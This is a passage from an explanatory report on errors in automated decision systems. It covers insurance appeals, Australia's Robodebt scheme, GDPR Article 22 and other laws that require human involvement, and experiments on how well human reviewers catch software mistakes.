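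The 95% success rate of appeals is alarming, and it is a good reason to look at the 82% of nursing facility denials that nobody appealed. It does not show that 95% of those were wrong too, because patients and doctors may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* has figures that fit this explanation. For two other kinds of care after a hospital stay, people appealed a larger share of denials (36% and 31%) and won less often (36% and 43%). Three kinds of care are too few to confirm the explanation, and insurers may have judged each kind differently.

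A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made an error, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, as KFF points out. A high reversal rate may also partly reflect a better appeal process. In 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which an independent reviewer automatically receives every appeal that the insurer rejects, which may make insurers more careful the first time someone appeals. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages, so a reported 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

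Low appeal rates are just as hard to interpret, because people who don't know they can appeal are unlikely to do so, however bad the decision. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

### What an audit found that appeals had missed

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a random audit that allows a rare comparison of the two kinds of evidence. Investigators sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and excluded three as ineligible. Coding experts checked the other 247 against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors examined the medical records when coverage depended on medical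 need.

The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the coverage rules, with a 95% range of 8.9% to 19.3%. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. Using that figure as the error rate for all denials would overestimate the rate about sixfold.

Counting only the reversals would have led to the opposite mistake, because it would have missed roughly four in five of the denials that met the rules. Those were still standing when the investigators asked for the files. The insurers had reversed the rest within three months, and these reversals made up 2.8% of all denials.

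Even this audit's error rate is uncertain. In one case, an insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit Medicare doesn't have. Insurers may add clinical criteria within certain bounds, but the guidance was too vague for the investigators to tell whether the regulator would have allowed some of the denials. The investigators also had only the records that the insurers supplied.

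The audit could also expose faults that affected many people, whereas a successful appeal would probably have corrected only one payment request. In a parallel sample of refused payments, one insurer found that its software had failed to send certain claims to staff for checking. It told the investigators that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that, after the 2026 findings on nursing facilities, the Inspector General planned a detailed review of a sample of case files. That is a sensible use of appeal figures, since they showed where to look and the files can show what went wrong. Patients who won their appeals had still waited, and KFF puts the delay from a denial at five to six days.

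### Robodebt

Australian officials received repeated evidence that their decisions were wrong but kept making them. The Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked her to prove the figure wrong. If she couldn't, or didn't reply, it demanded repayment.

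Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads her yearly income of A$13,000 evenly, at A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If, as a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. She would have a debt of A$2,275 even though she reported her income truthfully. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

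Australian officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the main legal objection to the scheme, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, was that it made a yearly average the sole basis for a debt, which shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

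People could challenge a debt raised under the Robodebt scheme at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, Professor Terry Carney issued the first of five rulings there that explained why the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for all or part of a debt, a minister said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

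Those 424 cases can't show what share of all the debts was wrong, just as nine successful appeals can't show the benefits office's error rate. But the reasoning in a ruling may apply to many people besides the one who appealed. If one sound ruling establishes that a yearly total can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, then every debt that rests only on a yearly total lacks evidence.

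The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal heard such cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions, as Justice Kyrou explained in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Federal Court of Australia). The rulings would have become public if the government had appealed, but it did not. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the Royal Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

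The department had another chance to stop in January 2017, when it paused the scheme after heavy public criticism. It resumed the scheme after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, decided in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Averaging continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke social security law. The government then announced that it would cancel the debts based on averaging and repay the money it had collected.

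### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported that the scheme's results were often inaccurate, that its method did not comply with the law, and that its demands had caused suffering. Several of the Commission's recommendations are meant to get results to people who can act on them. It recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

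The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, though it counted 56 and the Royal Commission's own list has 57. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* notes that a new tribunal opened in October 2024. The government did not move to regulate automated decisions in general until July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which was still before parliament that month, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

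### When to pause a system, and who decides

An office should decide in advance which findings will pause its system, because once the savings are in the budget, someone will usually want to wait for more data before pausing it. The pause can be partial. The benefits office, for example, could let the software keep flagging claims but hold back the orders to stop payments.

If the method itself is ruled unlawful, the office should pause every decision that depends on it, even while considering an appeal. After a technical fault, the office should pause the cases the fault could have affected, then reopen the earlier ones. A sudden rise in appeals or telephone calls, like the one at HMRC in autumn 2025, is weak evidence about the error rate, but it arrives early, so the office should respond with a random audit within days.

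When an audit result is uncertain, the office has to decide who bears the risk of a mistake. Suppose the benefits office has set a limit of 10% wrong flags, and its audit gives an estimate of 20%, with a range from 9% to 31%. The office should pause on the 20% estimate, even though the low end of the range is within the limit. An unnecessary pause leads to some overpayments that the office can try to recover later, but if it carries on, up to 155 people a month may lose money they need for rent. Pausing also harms claimants who really were overpaid, because they will owe more when the office catches up.

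With Robodebt, the department that ran the scheme also decided when to pause and restart it. The tribunal could correct the debts that came before it, and the Ombudsman depended on information from the officials under investigation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation doesn't mention a power to stop them. The Commission also proposed that the agency should not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. This would in effect give the person affected a limited power to pause the process. It protects people without anyone having to admit that the system is faulty, but only if they object. To protect everyone else, the power to pause should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the savings target and who has direct access to the audit results.

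Restarting a system should require evidence as well. In October 2026, Australia's employment department confirmed that some of its most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. Training records can't answer that objection, so the department would need to run the corrected system without imposing penalties, audit a random sample of the results, and publish the error rate before anyone loses money.

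## Which decisions does the law let a machine take without a person?

Even if an audit shows that a corrected system makes few mistakes, the office still needs to know whether the law lets the system decide without staff. Under some laws, that depends on how much harm the decision can do, and under others, on whether an official would have had any choice to make. In American health insurance, it depends largely on whether the decision approves or denies the request.

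Most European disputes turn on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It also lists exceptions and the safeguards that go with them.

A decision is solely automated when no person has a meaningful part in it. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that European data protection authorities have consistently required involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A clerk who types in a claim has no such role in the decision to stop the payment, and neither, in practice, does a caseworker who passes on every flag unread. The decision may also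 be made earlier than the organisation thinks, as it was with SCHUFA's credit scores.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as losing a benefit or a residence permit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Choosing which advertisement a person sees would not normally qualify, according to the trade news site PPC Land, but cutting off someone's earnings clearly does. Stopping a payment has a legal effect, so the benefits office can't avoid Article 22 by calling the stop temporary.

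An organisation may take a decision that meets both conditions only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions.

The benefits office needs a statute to automate its decisions. It has no contract with its claimants, and their consent would be a weak basis because a claimant who fears losing her money can hardly refuse. A bank has more options, since it can argue that an instant decision is necessary for the loan contract, though lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "necessary".

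Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises automated decisions must set out its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A disability benefit would therefore be harder to automate than a housing benefit that depends only on income.

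These safeguards can come after the decision. A bank that qualifies for the contract exception may refuse a loan automatically at midnight and let the applicant speak to an employee the next morning. But an organisation without an exception can't make the decision lawful by offering an appeal, because the right to contest is a condition for using an exception.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The phrase "right not to be subject" had caused a long disagreement because it could also be read as only a right that people had to invoke. The court rejected that reading, under which an organisation could automate everything until somebody objected, and people who didn't know that software had decided their case would never object. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey from April 2026 in which nearly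 two in five people were unaware that they could insist on human intervention in such a decision.

### An amendment that is still a draft

By early December 2026 the EU had not adopted any change to Article 22. The European Commission had proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package consists of two bills (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One amended the AI Act and became law in July 2026. The EU's institutions are still negotiating the other, which would amend the GDPR.

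The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would be much the same as the current exceptions, so the change is partly in emphasis.

The proposed wording on contracts would probably have more effect. Suppose a lender's staff could assess every application, but software does it faster. On a strict reading of the present text, full automation isn't necessary for the contract, because a person could do the work. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

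National governments then dropped the rewrite of Article 22 in their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, reopened the article but restored the right not to be subject to such decisions, along with the three exceptions and the safeguards.

On 21 October the governments settled their negotiating position on the whole bill. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to have one in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic because Parliament has paused work on the bill over a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish employers'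 confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

### Two Dutch courts and Uber's fraud team

Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so Dutch courts and the Dutch regulator have dealt with most of the disputes over its software. In the first, drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal whom Uber had accused of fraud challenged the closure of their accounts. They argued that software had dismissed them, which Article 22 forbids.

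Uber said its software flagged suspicious behaviour, which employees in a specialised risk team then investigated. It said two employees had to agree before an account could be closed permanently.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account, which it thought the drivers had not sufficiently contradicted, and concluded that the permanent closures were not solely automated. Software alone had imposed the earlier temporary blocks, but the court held that these fell outside Article 22 because they had no lasting effect.

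In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the permanent closures, finding too little evidence that the employees' part in the decisions had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees, based at an office in Kraków, had. The drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

In both courts, Uber could name a team, a procedure and a rule requiring two people to agree. The district court accepted this description because the drivers hadn't refuted it, although they had no access to the team's files. The appeal court expected Uber to show what its employees had contributed. The appeal court's approach is fairer, since only Uber could have produced the evidence. It also means that a company may lose such a case because its records are poor, even if its employees did look carefully at each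 driver.

### The €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to regulators on behalf of a separate group of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because, under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead.

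The Dutch authority's decision, dated 17 August 2026 and made public four days later, imposed a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It concerned software that monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. The CNIL lists three kinds of deactivation that the Dutch authority classed as automated decisions because no person took part:

- temporary deactivation on suspicion of fraud
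- temporary deactivation for low customer ratings
- permanent deactivation for low customer ratings

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The court cases concerned permanent closure for fraud, which isn't on that list, so the appeal judgment and the fine rest on different facts. The court asked whether employees' involvement in the decisions was real, while the regulator found that no employee was involved in the decisions it examined.

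The regulator's view of temporary blocks, though, is hard to reconcile with the 2021 ruling. The district court had thought the blocks too short to matter, but the regulator stressed that drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The regulator's view is more realistic for someone who lives on daily fares, although a block of ten minutes surely differs from one of ten days, and the published summaries don't give the length of the suspensions.

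Uber rejects the decision. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator. Logs showing who closed each account, and when, could settle that point.

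Uber's argument that drivers could dispute a suspension is a weaker defence under Article 22. If no exception covered the suspension, a later appeal could not make it lawful. If an exception did apply, for example because immediate suspension was necessary for Uber's contracts with drivers, the chance to obtain human intervention would be one of the required safeguards.

The company also calls the amount disproportionate. It told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. Even if that number is right, it covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published its own count, so outsiders can't judge how many people the violations affected.

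The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%, or roughly €1.78 billion. Reuters described it as the second largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. It is the fourth Dutch fine against Uber, and PPC Land reports that the company is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines.

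Uber has appealed. As of 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision, according to the European Data Protection Board.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis would have been different under the Commission's proposed text. That is plausible for the brief suspensions, because Uber could then have argued that automation was necessary for its contracts even though staff were available. Uber would still have had a duty to inform drivers.

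### Canada and Germany: the harm and the official's discretion

Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision's likely impact is greater. Before a department starts using a system, it completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. The effects range from small, brief and reversible at level I to very serious and irreversible at level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV people must take part at defined points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

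This approach puts the most staff time where mistakes do the most damage, but departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems. If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, it might describe the effect of a stopped payment as moderate and likely to be reversible, since it can pay the money back. That would put the system on level II and let it run without caseworkers. A claimant who has already lost her flat would call the effect high and hard to reverse, which would put the system on level III.

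Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion means that the law lets the official choose what to do, as in "the office may reduce the repayment in cases of hardship". A margin of judgment means that officials have some latitude in applying a vague term, such as when deciding whether a candidate is "suitable".

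In the invented benefits case, the rule that wages above 600 end entitlement for the month leaves no such choice, so software could apply it if a statute gave permission. But the German condition concerns the legal rule and has little to do with the facts, so software could still apply a mechanical rule to the wrong woman's wages. The same procedure law partly addresses this by requiring authorities that use automated systems to consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automatic process would miss. The person can provide those facts only if they know what the office is about to decide.

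Germany's social code has a separate, looser rule for social benefits. An authority may automate a decision completely unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. A German benefits office would have to decide which signs count as such a reason, and the differing addresses in the earlier example ought to be one.

### Britain and California: a person afterwards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the British version of the GDPR. They took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In EU law, the same condition comes from interpretation rather than from the text of the GDPR.

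The larger change is that British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. They need an ordinary legal basis for using the data and, as safeguards, must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

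Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers show how far EU and British law have diverged. In the EU, Uber needs an exception before its software may suspend a driver. In Britain, the same suspension could now be lawful if Uber informs the driver and a person reconsiders the case on request. The British rule lets organisations act quickly against real fraud, but it leaves an innocent driver without work until someone reads the complaint, and it protects only drivers who complain.

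California's rules apply to private businesses above certain sizes, not public bodies. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions. Those duties cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They do not cover a technology if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

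Businesses covered by the rules may still let software decide. They must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in principle, let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring, admission, pay and work-allocation systems are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully. A Californian job applicant may therefore be unable to stop software from rejecting her, although she can ask how it reached the result.

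### Platform workers: a person must close the account

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a much firmer rule for people who find work through apps. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The directive covers self-employed drivers as well as employees, and it makes no exception for short suspensions or for workers who have consented. The question that divided the Dutch district court and the regulator no longer arises for these decisions.

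The platform must also give written reasons for such a decision. If the worker asks for a review, a person has to answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

A fixed ban can delay urgent decisions. If software detects at three in the morning that someone has taken over a driver's account, suspending the account immediately is safer for passengers than waiting for an employee. A platform can comply by keeping staff on duty around the clock, but those employees may have only seconds for each case. The directive doesn't guarantee that the person deciding has time to think.

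Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not generally bind private companies directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline still depends on Article 22 and existing national law.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

In several American states, software may help a health insurer check whether a treatment is medically necessary (utilization review), but a denial requires a clinician. Most of these states let the software approve a request without a person.

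California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Under the bill's next sentence, only a physician or another competent health professional may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. Read by itself, that sentence could also cover approvals, which would bar software from approving care on its own.

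Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, avoids the ambiguity by prohibiting the use of an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Maryland's House Bill 820 followed in October 2025 with wording close to California's. Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77, in force since January 2026, is weaker because it only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's House Bill 2175 took effect in July 2026 and requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent judgment.

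These laws don't cover many patients. A federal statute prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and such plans cover a large share of American employees. For Medicare Advantage, a federal rule instead requires a physician or another appropriate health professional to review a case before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

The main argument for the asymmetry is that the two mistakes harm different parties. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer the price of a treatment, while a wrong denial can damage the patient's health, and the appeal figures show that most patients never contest one. A patient whose request the software approves also has no reason to want a person involved, since she gets what her doctor asked for, and sooner.

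Requiring a clinician only for denials also saves time. If a clinician needed ten minutes for each request, reviewing all of the nearly 53 million that Medicare Advantage insurers decided in 2024 would take about 8.8 million hours, while reviewing only the 4.1 million denials would take about 680,000 hours. The real saving would be smaller, because clinicians would also review requests that the software couldn't approve but that they then approved.

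One objection is that approvals can also do harm. An unnecessary operation carries risks, and insurers pass the cost of wasted treatment on to everyone who pays premiums. The objection is stronger outside medicine. A lender harms people when its software approves loans they can't repay, so a rule that treats every approval as harmless would work badly for credit.

A more serious problem is that software can influence denials without issuing any. If it approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a clinician, she knows that every file she sees has already failed a test, which may suggest a denial to her even though nobody has recommended one. An insurer could also set the approval threshold so high that ordinary requests wait for days. California's ban on software that delays care addresses this, but a rule that covers only denials doesn't. Travellers with a "hit" under the EU's planned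 travel authorisation scheme would face a similar wait.

The Inspector General's audit of Medicare Advantage denials suggests that reserving denials for professionals doesn't prevent wrong ones by itself. The federal rule on professional review was already in force when insurers issued the audited denials, and the audit still found wrong ones. Some of these may have been based on missing documents or other coverage conditions, for which the rule did not require a clinician.

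The asymmetry seems right for health insurance despite these weaknesses, as long as the insurer audits both the automatic approvals and how long other requests wait. The benefits office already works similarly, since unflagged claims continue automatically and only a caseworker may stop a payment.

### What the AI Act adds

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act mainly requires that people be able to supervise the software and intervene. It regulates whether software may act without a person only for biometric identification. The oversight duties have been postponed along with the logging rules, and begin in December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, hiring and credit.

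Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build some of them into the product and leave others for the deployer to carry out. The measures must enable the people overseeing the system to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

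Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. DLA Piper notes that the deployer controls much of what makes oversight work, including how long staff have for each case and how the organisation measures their productivity. Even a well-designed override button is of little use if caseworkers fall behind their targets whenever they press it.

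Neither article requires a person to examine every case. The benefits office might satisfy the AI Act by appointing a trained supervisor who watches the number of flags, checks samples and can switch the software off. But if the software stopped each payment by itself, every stop would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, and the office would need a statute that authorised it. If a caseworker reviews each flag, Article 22 may no longer apply, but the office may still not satisfy the AI Act, because reviewing single files doesn't amount to monitoring the system.

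The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a camera with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match, such as stopping a passer-by, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

According to the Act's preamble, the two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log entry for each verification is sufficient, so that the check causes no unnecessary delay. How much the second check adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. If the second officer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match, she may agree without comparing the faces herself, and the log will look the same as if she had.

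EU or national lawmakers can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the Act's strictest human check may be missing where people need it most.

The table sets the rules side by side, with their status in early December 2026.

| Rule and status | What a machine may do alone | Where a person must act |
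|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22; in force, amendment still under negotiation | Make decisions without significant effects; make significant ones if a contract, a statute or explicit consent allows it | In any other significant decision, before it takes effect; on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Canada's directive; in force for federal departments | Decide at impact levels I and II | At defined points and in the final decision at levels III and IV |
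| Germany, general administrative procedure; in force | Issue a decision that a legal provision allows to be automated, if it involves no discretion or margin of judgment | Wherever the authority has discretion or a margin of judgment |
| Germany, social benefits; in force | Issue a decision if nothing in the case calls for an official | When there is a reason to handle the case individually |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; in force since February 2026 | Make most significant decisions, with safeguards | Afterwards, if the person asks; stricter conditions apply to sensitive data |
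| California, automated decision technology; compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Make significant decisions after notice, subject to an opt-out with exceptions | In an appeal, if the business offers one in place of the opt-out |
| EU Platform Work Directive; national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Monitor work and flag suspected problems, within the directive's limits | In any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and in its review |
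| State health insurance laws in California, Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona; in force | Generally, approve care | In denials for lack of medical necessity, though Nebraska bars only denials based solely on AI |
| Medicare Advantage; in force | Approve care | In reviewing a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; from December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | Produce outputs and decisions that other law allows | In overseeing the system, with the power to override or stop it |
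| AI Act, Article 14(5), remote biometric identification; from December 2027 | Propose a match | Two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, unless an exemption applies |

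## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Many of these rules rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but miss many others, and a wrong recommendation can make them less accurate than if they had worked alone. The results vary widely with the task and with how easily the reviewer can check the answer.

### Hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI recommendations, participants favoured the two groups about equally. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured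 white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other group, they favoured that group just as often. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

Because four of the candidates were equally good, a participant lost nothing by following the software in any one round. The bias shows only across many choices, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly software can steer people than of whether they spot a visible mistake.

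Professionals with money at stake behaved quite differently. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

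A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw grades from software that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from software that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on this software might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its software as often as the second group did. Neither group followed the software very often, and even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software, but the researchers had trained it on the same group of applicants, which probably exaggerated its advantage.

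This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Participants working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the discriminatory version, even though a professional made every choice.

One difference between the two experiments may explain the results. Wilson's participants had almost no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation could decide their choice, while Gaudeul's participants had their own views about education, income and interviews, and used them.

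Reviewers improved the results in a study of real recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each search, software suggested 100 people, and recruiters could check the list or skip it. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a result of 1 means equal chances.

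| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters searching without the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters checking the suggestions, then searching | 0.85 |

In the combined process, the candidates recruiters accepted from the software's list scored 0.79, and those they found afterwards scored 0.88. Much of the improvement therefore came from recruiters' freedom to look beyond the list. A caseworker who can only confirm or reject a flag doesn't have that freedom. Recruiters decided when to check the suggestions, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

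### Debt claims in Los Angeles

Checking debt claims is closer to the benefits office's work, because the reviewer compares a claim with documents and the person affected is usually absent. Defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court. When they don't, the company suing them can request a default judgment, and court staff check whether its papers meet the legal requirements.

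Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built software that checks seven of these requirements and quotes the passages that support each answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each student 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students used the software.

Students using the software judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than students working alone, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided. Six cases had a fault in the chain of companies that had owned the debt, and both groups found only half of these faults.

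This is the most encouraging recent experiment for supporters of human review, but the students were new to the work and had more time than court staff get.

### Medicine

Doctors do worse when their software is wrong, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

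No group in that trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations made them much less accurate than they were without AI, while correct ones helped them a great deal.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known earlier result, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had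 invented the suggestions, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

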